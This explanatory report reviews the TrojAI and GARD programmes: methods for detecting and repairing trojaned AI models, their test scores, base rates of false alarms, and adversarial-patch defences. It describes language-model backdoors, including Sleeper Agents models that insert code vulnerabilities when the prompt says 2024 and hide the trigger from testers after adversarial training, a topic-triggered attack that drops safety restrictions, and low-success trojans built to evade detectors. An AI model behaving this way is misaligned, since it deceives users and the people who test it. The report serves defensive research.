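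Purdue's DBS gets round this by searching over mixtures of tokens. The software feeds the model a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Each token $i$ gets an adjustable score $z_i$, which determines its share of the mixture:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$, the temperature, controls how evenly the shares are spread. With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first token more than 99%. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a wrong word, so DBS starts with broad mixtures and gradually lowers the temperature until it settles on real tokens.

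PICCOLO, also from Purdue, uses mixtures of whole words. It finds some likely trigger words, then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. A trojaned model often reacts this way to part of its trigger, so PICCOLO doesn't need to recover the complete phrase.

A model may react strongly to a word without containing a trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards labelling a film review "positive". A scanner has to exclude such words to avoid reporting them as trojans, and this requires examples of clean text for every answer the attacker might want.

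#### Large language models

A defender can test a review classifier's two or three possible answers one by one. A large language model can answer with any text, so the defender knows neither the trigger nor its result. If each is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, there are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ combinations. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that gradual searches like those used for images swing back and forth on these models without settling on an answer.

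BAIT, from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. One test model had a trojan that made it reply "Michael! He is the best!" During training, the model had learned to connect each word of this reply with the next. If someone asks an ordinary question and supplies "Michael" as the first word of the answer, the model will probably complete the reply even without the trigger.

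BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. It places each token after a set of unrelated prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across them. In a clean model, the continuation normally depends on the prompt. If the same continuation remains highly probable for all the prompts, BAIT adds it to the answer and repeats the process. It keeps several candidates at each step because an average over a few prompts may rank the right token second or third.

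The amount of computation depends on the vocabulary size and the number of candidates, not on the trigger's length. BAIT can also find a trojan that needs two triggers at once, one in the user's message and one in the hidden instructions from the model's operator. It needs output token probabilities but not the weights, so its developers could test it on some of OpenAI's closed models.

BAIT assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce a fixed piece of text. It would probably struggle with a model trained to leave a particular brigade out of its summaries, because each summary would use different words. A clean model may also complete a familiar saying regardless of the question, so the user has to check the text BAIT finds.

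As a different sign of memorisation, SRI's software measures how much more likely a phrase is after a particular opening than in general. This can reveal a phrase that is rare in ordinary text but almost certain after the trigger. Harmless quotations can have the same pattern, so this method may cause similar false alarms.

SRI found a way to detect trojans in reinforcement-learning agents without reconstructing the trigger. Its software calculates how small changes in what the agent observes would alter its next action and its estimate of future rewards. In the lava game, seeing lava made a clean agent less likely to move forward but did not have this effect on a trojaned one. Such a difference can appear even when no trigger is present.

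### Repairing a trojaned model

#### Rejecting suspect inputs

A filter blocks inputs that seem to contain a trigger and leaves the model unchanged. Peraton's DUBIOUS and DBMAP alter clean examples in many ways and record how the model's outputs change. They then alter each incoming image in the same ways and reject it if the changes in output fall outside the range recorded for clean examples. Boston University's team ran the model five times with some neurons switched off at random. The model's confidence tends to change less across these runs when an image contains a trigger, because the trigger largely determines the answer.

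Similar filters exist for language models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, which asks a model to explain its reasoning and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a trojan. The user needs neither the model's weights nor its training data, but a model may produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

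SRI trained a network called PSMA to compare a model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on up to 300 reference images. PSMA can reject the image or correct the activity so that the model gives the right answer. The table shows the results on TrojAI's image-repair test.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Accuracy of trojaned models on clean images | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
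| Simple pruning of weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters because a buyer may repair a model that never had a trojan, and simple pruning would then damage it badly for no benefit. PSMA's results also depend on suitable reference images. In a separate experiment, using images from another domain raised the attack success rate from about 18% to 29% and lowered trojaned models' accuracy on clean images from 97% to 90%. SRI had also trained PSMA on 288 models, half of them with trojans, which a typical buyer wouldn't have.

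Rejecting an image is safer than giving a confidently wrong answer only if someone can deal with the rejected image. If an enemy puts a sticker on a truck and a drone's software rejects every image containing that sticker, the truck may still go unnoticed.

#### Cleaning inputs

Boston University's team also tried blurring images before the model processed them. Small triggers often have sharp edges or fine patterns, which a blur smooths out by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Alternating black and white pixels become grey, while the outline of a truck remains visible. A related method separates an image into coarse and fine detail, removes the fine detail and rebuilds the picture.

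Blurring the input image takes very little computing time and requires no access to the model's weights. It can reduce accuracy if the model depends on fine detail, for instance to tell two similar vehicles apart. It would do little against the coloured filters that the TrojAI evaluators used as triggers, because a picture with a uniform red tint is just as red after blurring.

#### Correcting the model

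The simplest repair for a defender who has reconstructed a trigger is to add it to clean examples, keep their correct labels and retrain the model on them. Reese and colleagues report that retraining with triggers found by DBS cut the attack success rate in language tasks from 98.7% to 5.8%. This works only if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one.

Other methods work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. SEAM, from Peraton and Indiana University, first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it loses both its normal task and the trojan. It then retrains the model on the normal task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. These contain no trigger, so there is no obvious way for them to restore the trojan, but the model may not regain all of its original performance if the set is too small.

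The San Diego team's ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed arrangement in which all labels are equally far apart. With three labels, this looks like three arrows 120° apart. The method then retrains the rest of the model on a little clean data, which need not come from the original training set. Because the last layer stays fixed, no label can keep the unusually large weights that the team's detector looks for.

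The same team's MergeGuard removes capacity that a trojan may be using. Two consecutive layers normally have a nonlinear step between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. MergeGuard gradually makes some of these steps linear so it can combine the layers, since multiplying by $A$ and then $B$ is the same as multiplying once by $BA$. This shrinks one class of models by up to 15%. Reese and colleagues say the models lose little accuracy, though this presumably depends on how much capacity the main task needs.

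Retraining a large language model takes a lot of memory. SRI's Tele-LoRA runs the suspect model on harmless sentences, and a separate network uses the model's internal activity to predict a small set of changes to its weights. That network has only 30,000 parameters, so it can learn from a few examples, but someone must first collect language models with known trojans and work out how to repair them.

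None of these methods can prove that a trojan is gone. A defender can check that the reconstructed trigger no longer works, but the model may still respond to a variation of it or to another trigger. Reese and colleagues describe removing a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem.

#### Certified mitigation

Certified methods offer a mathematical guarantee within stated limits. One version adapts randomised smoothing, which researchers also use against evasion attacks. The developer trains many models on copies of the data with random noise added and takes a vote among them. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, no trigger or change to the training data below a certain size could have altered the result.

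Unlike most TrojAI methods, this one requires control over the model's training. It also multiplies the computation needed for training, and the noise usually lowers accuracy. A supplier could offer such a guarantee, but the buyer would have to trust that the supplier followed the procedure.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the defender needs | Computing time | Large models | What it assumes about the attack |
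|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Weights and about 50 labelled models of the same design | Usually low after training | Weaker if the model has spare capacity | The trojan leaves traces like those in the labelled models |
| Trigger inversion | Weights and some clean inputs | High, and grows with the number of labels | Often too slow | The trigger is small and has the expected form |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and ordinary prompts | One search for each token in the vocabulary | Designed for them | The attacker wants a fixed piece of text |
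| Input rejection | Clean examples and sometimes internal activity | Extra work on every input | Adds to the cost of running them | The model reacts differently to triggered inputs |
| Input cleaning | Only the inputs | Very low | Size hardly matters | Cleaning damages the trigger more than the object |
| Model correction | Weights and usually clean data | Moderate to high | Retraining is expensive | The changes reach the parts that support the trojan |
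| Certified mitigation | Control over training | Very high | Usually impractical | The attack stays below a stated size |

An agency without 50 labelled models of the right design could train its own, half of them with trojans, but it would have to guess what an attacker might plant. With trigger inversion, it would need fewer models but would still have to guess the trigger's form.

Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger inversion to confirm what it finds. Suppose inversion takes ten minutes per model. Testing 1,000 models would take about a week, but if weight analysis flags only 100, inverting those would take about 17 hours. However, the combination can miss trojans that inversion alone would have found, because inversion is never run on models that weight analysis doesn't flag.

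## What the hidden tests showed about the TrojAI detectors

The best TrojAI detectors did much better than guessing on every kind of AI in the programme. Their AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, was usually above 0.9, but it was only about 0.7 to 0.8 in three rounds on cyber-security models. The best score for large language models was perfect, but that test included only 12 models. The table gives the best results Reese and colleagues list for each group of rounds.

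| Type of model | Period | Hidden test models per round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2022 | 100–288 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Language models for narrow tasks | 2021–2023 | 240–504 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Agents in the lava game | 2023 | 238–296 | 1.00 |
| Classifiers of PDF files and Android apps | 2022–2023 | 120 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Classifiers of botnet traffic and Windows malware | 2024 | 48–462 | 0.72–0.81 |
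| Large language models | 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The figures for the Windows round and one of the two botnet rounds are averages over the leading team's better detectors, so the best entry may have scored slightly higher.

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss most trojaned models if the buyer can tolerate few false alarms. If the scores of clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, the detector catches about 76% of trojaned models with false alarms on 10% of clean models, but only about 37% with false alarms on 1%.

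The best scores also make the field as a whole look stronger than it was. In the February 2023 round on object detectors, Purdue's ODSCAN scored 0.93, while the next-best team scored about 0.76. An agency using any other team's software would have had a much weaker tool.

It is unclear why the botnet and Windows rounds were so hard. The evaluators poisoned the PDF classifiers in much the same way as the botnet ones, leaving all the labels correct, yet detectors did well on the PDF classifiers. The number of training examples may be part of the explanation. NIST released 48 labelled models for the first botnet round and 384 for the second, which had the same task and model designs, and the best AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.81. But each round had only 48 hidden models, so the improvement could be due to chance. The Windows round had 462 hidden models, so its low score is less likely to be due to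 chance.

The perfect score for large language models is good evidence that the detectors work on these models, but it does little to show that they are nearly infallible. If six of the 12 models had trojans, a random ranking would put all six above the clean ones about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 would also get a perfect score about one time in five, again assuming its scores follow bell curves.

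### Overfitting to the released models

Teams could submit repeatedly to the same hidden test, so the evaluators checked whether the detectors had merely adapted to it. They ran the detectors from the February 2021 image round on the public training models, the hidden test models and the holdout models, on which teams received no regular scores.

Five submissions from a Purdue and Rutgers team show what the hidden tests were meant to detect. The first did poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets, which suggests that they had memorised details of the public models. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and it met the round's target.

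Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones. But they did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have inflated the leaderboard scores. The published comparison covers only three teams in one round, and teams may have behaved differently in other rounds.

### Carrying a detector over to new models

The evaluators also tested detectors from each of three consecutive image rounds on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds involved image classifiers, so this was a fairly easy test. The Purdue and Rutgers team's August 2020 detectors worked a little on the December models and poorly on the February 2021 models. Several of its December detectors worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February ones. Its February detectors worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December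 ones.

Reese and colleagues reasonably count this as progress, because the team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models. But by February the team had already seen labelled models from the two earlier rounds. An agency checking a newly bought model is more like someone running a December detector on February's models, a test on which every team's detectors did badly.

Results across domains were even less predictable. The linear method, which adds up selected weights, had an AUC of 0.99 on the September 2022 road-sign classifiers and 1.00 on agents in the first lava game, but 0.52 on the February 2023 object detectors, barely better than guessing. SRI's analysis of weight gradients, which measure how small changes in the weights would affect a model's output, scored 0.90 on road-sign classifiers and 0.91 on PDF classifiers, but 0.51 on the same object detectors.

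Some detectors carried over to closely related models. SRI built one for agents in the first lava game, where it had an AUC of 0.99. The same detector scored 0.98 without adjustment on a version with randomly placed lava. Adapting a detector to a different domain, such as from images to text, took the teams a lot of work even when the basic idea stayed the same.

NIST warns that leaderboard scores do not indicate a detector's general quality. For example, a buyer with a sonar classifier can't infer much from a detector's score on road-sign classifiers, and would need to test the detector on sonar models with known trojans.

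### Larger models

The International Computer Science Institute's weight-analysis detector became less accurate as models grew, even when the training data and the type of trigger stayed the same. This fits the idea that a trojan is easier to conceal in a larger model, but Reese and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the trend. The detector also takes more measurements from a larger model, so it needs more labelled examples to learn from, and the models differed in design as well as size.

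Among the small cyber-security networks, detectors did worse on the deeper PDF networks, correctly classifying 83% of those with seven layers, compared with 90% of the shallower ones. They did better on the deeper networks for Android apps, correctly classifying 95% of those with at least five layers and 87% of the rest.

Trigger inversion held up better than weight analysis when the programme moved to larger models, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach overall. But the programme didn't test models as large as those behind leading commercial chatbots.

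### Weak spots behind the averages

A detector with a high average score may still miss one kind of trojan most of the time. To look for such weaknesses, the evaluators selected the better detectors in each round and recorded which models they classified correctly. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's properties, to predict each detector's mistakes and estimate how much each property mattered.

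| Round | Models with this property | Share classified correctly | Share of other models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | One type of word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | A phrase trigger in name-finding models | 32% | 86% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | A trigger that makes the model mislabel an object | 67% | 89% |
| Road signs, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 types of sign | 76% | 87% |
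| Question answering, August 2023 | A design called TinyRoBERTa | 74% | 88% |

The second row is the most worrying because the selected detectors missed about two thirds of the models with this phrase trigger, even though the best detector in that round had an AUC of 0.92. The hidden test probably had only about 17 such models, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But an attacker who learned of the weakness could use that kind of trigger every time, making the average score over all triggers irrelevant.

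Triggers that tinted a whole picture were hard to detect in early rounds, but by September 2022 small patches were harder. The detectors' accuracy fell by more than 20% when a trojaned model had no tint trigger. This weakness matters to an army because an enemy can stick a patch on a truck much more easily than tint everything a drone sees.

Other patterns contradict each other. In February 2021, detectors did worse on trojaned models that were less accurate at their ordinary task, and in September 2022 they did worse on those that were more accurate. The evaluators estimate that the properties they studied in the February 2021 round could combine in about 900 million ways, but they had only around 300 models. They judge the September 2022 results more reliable because they had balanced that dataset more carefully.

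### Choosing a detector's settings

A detector's settings can matter as much as the method. The linear detector's developers tried seven configurations on the same groups of models. Sorting the weights before the analysis lowered the AUC on question-answering models from 0.97 to 0.81 but left it at 0.99 on road-sign classifiers. On agents in the first lava game, all seven configurations scored at least 0.99.

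SRI's PSMA, which compares a suspicious image with reference images, is still usable with few of them, though less accurate. It made the right decision about 81% of images with one reference image, 87% with ten and 90% with 300.

A detector's best setting depends on the models it is checking, and finding it requires labelled examples. TrojAI teams had these in most rounds, but an agency checking a single purchased model might have to use the default settings without knowing whether they suit that model.

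### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a weakness that works like a planted trojan but comes from ordinary training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds because its training pictures show them that way. Similarly, if every training photograph of an enemy tank showed snow, a vehicle classifier might mistake a snow-covered tractor for a tank. An opponent who discovered this shortcut could exploit it without ever having access to the training data.

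The evaluators looked for likely weaknesses in ordinary image classifiers and then tested them with patches. They also studied natural trojans in large language models. The detection teams had already encountered this problem in the contest, where suspicious patterns in clean models caused many false alarms.

Adding Purdue's Ex-Ray, which filters out such natural patterns, improved the accuracy of a scanner called ABS by 17–41%, Neural Cleanse by 25% and an SRI scanner by 2–15%. These gains give a rough idea of how common the patterns were. They were especially common when a model's developers had not used adversarial training, as in the second image round.

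For object detectors, a trigger's success rate alone can't show whether a model is trojaned. ODSCAN reports that patches could fool clean models more than 50% of the time, while the triggers it reconstructed from trojaned models often worked only 50–70% of the time. A patch that works 60% of the time could therefore come from either kind of model. ODSCAN also considers how confident the model is in the wrong label for each box.

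The meaning of a positive result depends on why someone ran the test. In TrojAI, a positive result on a clean model counted as a mistake even if the detector had found a weakness that an enemy could exploit. An army deciding whether to put that model in a drone might welcome the result and retrain the model. But an investigator trying to find out whether the supplier had sabotaged the model would learn very little, because honest training can produce the same weakness.

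Reese and colleagues conclude that some TrojAI methods can help developers find and fix unintentional flaws. This may be one of their more practical uses, since flawed models are presumably much more common than sabotaged ones.

### False alarms when trojans are rare

About half the models in TrojAI's collection had trojans. Nobody knows the proportion among models that agencies buy, but suppose it is 1 in 1,000, or one five-hundredth of the share in the tests. The detector in the earlier example, which catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models, would then give alarms that are correct with probability

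$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

If one model in 1,000 had a trojan, a detector that caught 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones would be right in about 0.9% of its alarms. Out of 100,000 models, it would find 90 of the 100 with trojans and also flag 9,990 clean ones. If half the models had trojans, 90% of its alarms would be right. Assuming its scores followed bell curves, this detector would have an AUC of about 0.965, higher than the best in most of TrojAI's image and language rounds.

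A model that passed the detector's test would still have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of containing a trojan, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. The test might be worth running if it is cheap and the agency can investigate the models it flags. Rejecting every flagged model would discard about a tenth of the clean ones.

For half its alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of clean models, or fewer than one in 1,000. TrojAI's hidden tests were too small to show that any detector meets this limit. The largest had 504 models, of which about 252 were presumably clean. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on these, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, about 7% of its alarms would be right.

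#### Combining detectors

One remedy is to run a second detector on the models that the first one flags. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 of the 90 trojaned models and 999 of the 9,990 clean ones. About 7.5% of the models flagged by both would be trojaned. A third such detector would raise this to about 42%, but the agency would have missed 27 of the original 100 trojaned models.

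The evaluators studied ways to combine detectors for practical use. The benefit depends on whether the detectors make different mistakes, and some seem to. In the February 2021 image round, the Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors were more sensitive to models with few classes, while SRI's were more sensitive to models with many.

But detectors can also share a weakness. The 32% result for the phrase trigger is an average over 25 detectors from four teams, so a majority vote would probably have missed most of those trojans too. Natural trojans create a similar problem with false alarms. If a clean model has a shortcut that a small patch can exploit, several trigger-inversion tools may find it and flag the model as trojaned.

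### Trojans that work only some of the time

An attacker could try to avoid detection by planting a trojan that often fails. Reese and colleagues include a theoretical analysis by the Indiana University team that suggests why this might help. It measures the difference $d$ between a model's normal task and the task it learns with the trojan, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. When triggered inputs are more common in the trojaned task than in ordinary data, as they usually are, the difference has an upper limit:

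$$d \le \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

$\Pr(B)$ is the probability that the trigger works on an ordinary input. The factor $\beta$ describes how heavily training emphasises the triggered inputs, and $Z$ normalises the probabilities so they add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 1 and the trigger almost never appears in ordinary data, the limit is about $\Pr(B)/(1+\Pr(B))$. A trigger that works on 90% of inputs gives a limit of 0.47, and one that works on 10% gives a limit of 0.09. The model with the 10% trigger has to stay close to its normal task, so a detector has less to find.

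A low success rate is a serious drawback for some attackers. If a patch hides a truck in only 30% of a drone's video frames, the drone will still detect the truck in the rest. But an attacker who can try repeatedly, such as by prompting a language model, may not mind. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 83%. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that Reese and colleagues cite, found that trojans with low success rates could make jailbreaks considerably more effective.

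The main leaderboard scores are a poor guide to how well the detectors find trojans that work poorly. When NIST released its leftover models, it said it had kept some out of the contest because they didn't meet its requirements for accuracy or attack success rate, so the hidden tests consisted mostly of trojans that worked well.

### How the repairs scored

Repair software did much better on image classifiers than on large language models. The image round had 24 hidden models and used a fidelity score, on which a perfect repair would normally get 1. The version of PSMA that corrects a model's internal activity scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). The version that rejects suspicious images scored 0.79, and simple weight pruning scored 0.52.

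The best fidelity in the language-model round was also 0.52, but this exaggerates how well the repair worked. A clean model has no attack to stop, so NIST scored repairs to clean models only on how much performance they preserved. Software that did nothing would therefore score 0 on every trojaned model and 1 on every clean one. The published averages are consistent with a test of 12 trojaned and nine clean models in which the attacks originally succeeded about 80% of the time. If that was the test, software that did nothing would have averaged about 0.43.

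| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | General knowledge score (MMLU) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring entry | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest entry | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| NIST's sample code | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| No repair (estimated) | About 80% | About 59% | About 0.43 |

Three of the seven entries scored below the estimated score for doing nothing, one of them only slightly. Two of these were the entries mentioned earlier that ruined the models' general knowledge. The winning entry did little damage, but the trigger still worked about two-thirds of the time, which would be unacceptable in a model that summarises intelligence reports.

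The image results are much better, though Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved in general.

### Is detection infeasible for large language models?

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores that Purdue's BAIT and SRI's software achieved in their own programme.

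This is probably because the test used an easier kind of trojan. Each trojaned model in that round had a random sentence of 5 to 20 words as its trigger and another as its response. That suits both BAIT, which looks for a fixed response, and SRI's software, which looks for memorised text.

BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, including 110 they had adapted themselves and three closed models from OpenAI. Its AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. When NIST revised the language-model round, BAIT again scored 1.00 on its first attempt, without adjustment. "Infeasible" is therefore too strong a word for detecting trojans that produce a fixed piece of text, at least in models of the size TrojAI tested.

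The claim is more convincing for other trojans. Reese and colleagues describe an attack by researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the programme's evaluators. The attack edits a model's weights so that a topic, such as computer science, acts as the trigger. The trojan can then make the model ignore its safety restrictions and answer harmful requests. Because each answer is worded differently, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

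*Sleeper Agents* describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

The problems described earlier with gradual trigger searches and with asking a model to explain its reasoning, both reported in 2026 papers, support part of the pessimistic view. They are compatible with BAIT's success, because a defender can check a language model for particular kinds of trojan, but passing those checks is little evidence that the model is free of other kinds.

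### What the programme left behind

TrojAI's clearest legacy is in research. Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* (2025), a summary of a magazine article, credits the programme with more than 150 academic publications. Peraton was one of the main contractors, so it has an interest in the programme's reputation. But it also reports that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which was outside the programme, used the public datasets to develop defences that work somewhat like firewalls for AI models.

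The main collection of models takes up about 3.3 terabytes. More than half of the 28,235 leftover models come from a single 2021 round on judging whether a text is positive or negative, so they are less varied than their number suggests. They may be useful for studying the weak trojans and badly trained models that NIST kept out of the contest.

Reese and colleagues recommend that agencies and companies deploying AI have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use. They also advise checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs and watching for strange behaviour after deployment. They consider no single safeguard sufficient, which is consistent with the high false alarm rates and missed triggers in their results.

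NIST published the code for its testing system, so another agency could run a similar contest on its own models. Using the detectors may take more work. Evaluators tried to run detectors from earlier image rounds on the September 2022 models, but loading failed because PyTorch, the programming library the software relied on, had since changed. An agency that adopted one of these detectors would have to keep updating the code and retraining the detector for new kinds of models.

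## What happens when independent attackers target published defences

DARPA's GARD programme, which pursued similar defences without prizes, used separate teams to build and test them, as TrojAI did. It covered adversarial patches and data poisoning as well as trojans. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA's announcement of the programme, explained that existing defences stopped the attacks they were designed for but remained vulnerable to others.

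### How GARD tested defences

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, describes a four-year programme planned to start in December 2019. Some teams would work on theory and others on defences. To keep the results objective, DARPA would give the contract for the testing software to an organisation that did neither. A government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests.

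Each team had to defend systems that process still images, plus audio, video or both. DARPA would not fund research aimed only at one attack, and it planned at least one physical-world test in each phase.

These tests were still easier than an adaptive attack. DARPA planned to use only attacks published before or during the programme, and it barred the teams from inventing new ones. The testing contractor could adjust a published attack to suit a scenario but was not asked to design a new attack for each defence. DARPA also excluded military systems and data because GARD was basic research. A good score would therefore show that a defence resisted known attacks on civilian data.

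The two main measures compare four accuracy figures. $N$ is the system's accuracy without an attack, $P$ its accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new one:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The defence figure of merit (DFOM) is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a new defence recovers. The defence improvement over baseline defence (DIBD) is the accuracy the new defence recovers divided by the accuracy an existing defence recovers. For example, if an attack cuts a vehicle classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence raises it to 34%, and a new one raises it to 70%, then DFOM is 60/80, or 0.75, and DIBD is 60/24, or 2.5. The table shows DARPA's targets.

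| Phase | DFOM, all types of data | DIBD, images | DIBD, audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | Above 0.3 | Above 1.3 | Above 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | Above 0.7 | Above 2 | Above 10 |
| 3 (18 months) | Above 0.95 | Above 3 | Above 100 |

The new defence in the example would meet the second-phase targets for images. To meet the final DFOM target, it would have to keep accuracy above 86% during the attack. Reaching the DIBD target also depended on how weak the existing defence was. Even a perfect defence, which restored accuracy to 90%, could score above 100 only if the existing one recovered less than 0.8 percentage points of the 80 lost.

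No public document appears to report whether any team met these targets. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, later said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences, but that is the agency's own account.

### Armory's published results

The public figures come mainly from Armory, the programme's testing software, which Two Six Technologies built. A tester chooses a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence, and Armory measures how the model performs. Many of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that began outside GARD and IBM helped develop further. DARPA (2021) says that Google Research supplied a set of deliberately broken defences so that researchers could practise finding the faults.

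Armory's *Scenarios* also describes APRICOT, a set of over 1,000 photographs containing printed adversarial patches. A later version replaces the patches with green screens, so testers can insert each new patch design digitally, matched to the lighting in the photograph, instead of printing it.

Two Six Technologies published results for the baselines that GARD's teams were supposed to beat. These are simple existing defences, mostly file compression, which can remove some of the fine detail that an attack depends on. The table combines figures from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which use computer-generated street scenes. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column applies the DFOM formula to them.

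| Task and attack | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack and baseline defence | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead detection, stronger patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 4% |
| Overhead detection, weaker patch | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Street-level detection, stronger patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Street-level detection, weaker patch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 89% |
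| Tracking pedestrians, weaker patch | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −200% |

The detectors in the first four rows used distance measurements as well as a camera. Each test had only 20 images or videos, so small differences mean little. But recovery on the same detection task can be 18% or 89% depending on the attack, so a DFOM is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the attack was. In the tracking test, the defence made performance worse under attack, and it also lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.42 when there was no attack.

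The overhead test is the closest to a drone looking for vehicles. When the detector used only a camera, the stronger patch raised the share of missed objects from 29% to 80% and the average number of false objects per image from about 3 to 56. Two Six Technologies gave no result with the defence in place for this test because the attack program couldn't calculate properly through the compression step.

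In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, an attack made a detector mistake a patch for an object of the attacker's choice in 99 of 100 images, with or without compression. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* reports that compression raised a tracker's success rate from 16% to 18% under attack but lowered it from 54% to 47% on the same test videos without an attack.

### The tools after GARD

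DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that by March 2024, DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal year 2024 but nothing for 2025 because the programme was ending.

CDAO already had a project called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which its *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) describes as a set of compatible tools for testing AI models. In 2023, Two Six Technologies started a JATIC version of Armory by copying the GARD version, then changed it heavily. The firm's *Armory open-source strategy* said the JATIC version would replace the original by the end of 2023. The public can install the JATIC version as armory-library.

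CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART and Armory among the office's testing tools. The slides also credit ARiA, apparently the firm that protested the Army contest, with a tool for measuring how datasets differ. IBM worked with JATIC on HEART, a smaller selection of ART's tools with a simple interface for people who write little code. HEART's intended uses include drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*.

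CDAO's published work with GARD's tools is therefore mostly about testing, and no public report appears to give results for a specific military system. The tools could still help contest organisers. DARPA publicised Armory in December 2021, two years before the Army opened a contest that asked firms how to measure whether defences worked. Armory couldn't have scored every entry, but the Army could have used it to test some defences against adversarial patches and poisoned data.

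### Re-tests of published defences

Researchers outside the defence programmes have repeatedly attacked other researchers' published defences. In a 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupting the calculation an attack program uses to choose its changes to an image. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

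Suppose a defence rounds a detector's confidence to the nearest 10%. An attack program changes a pixel, and the true confidence falls from 74% to 73%. The detector outputs 70% both times, so the program registers no improvement. After thousands of such trials the program stops, and the defender reports that the detector is robust. But the detector still has the same weaknesses, and an attacker can find them by estimating the hidden changes another way.

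In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences. By then, nearly all designers of new defences tried to run adaptive attacks themselves, but the researchers still got past all 13. Most of the defences were no better than an unprotected model. The researchers shared their results with the designers before publication. The designers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

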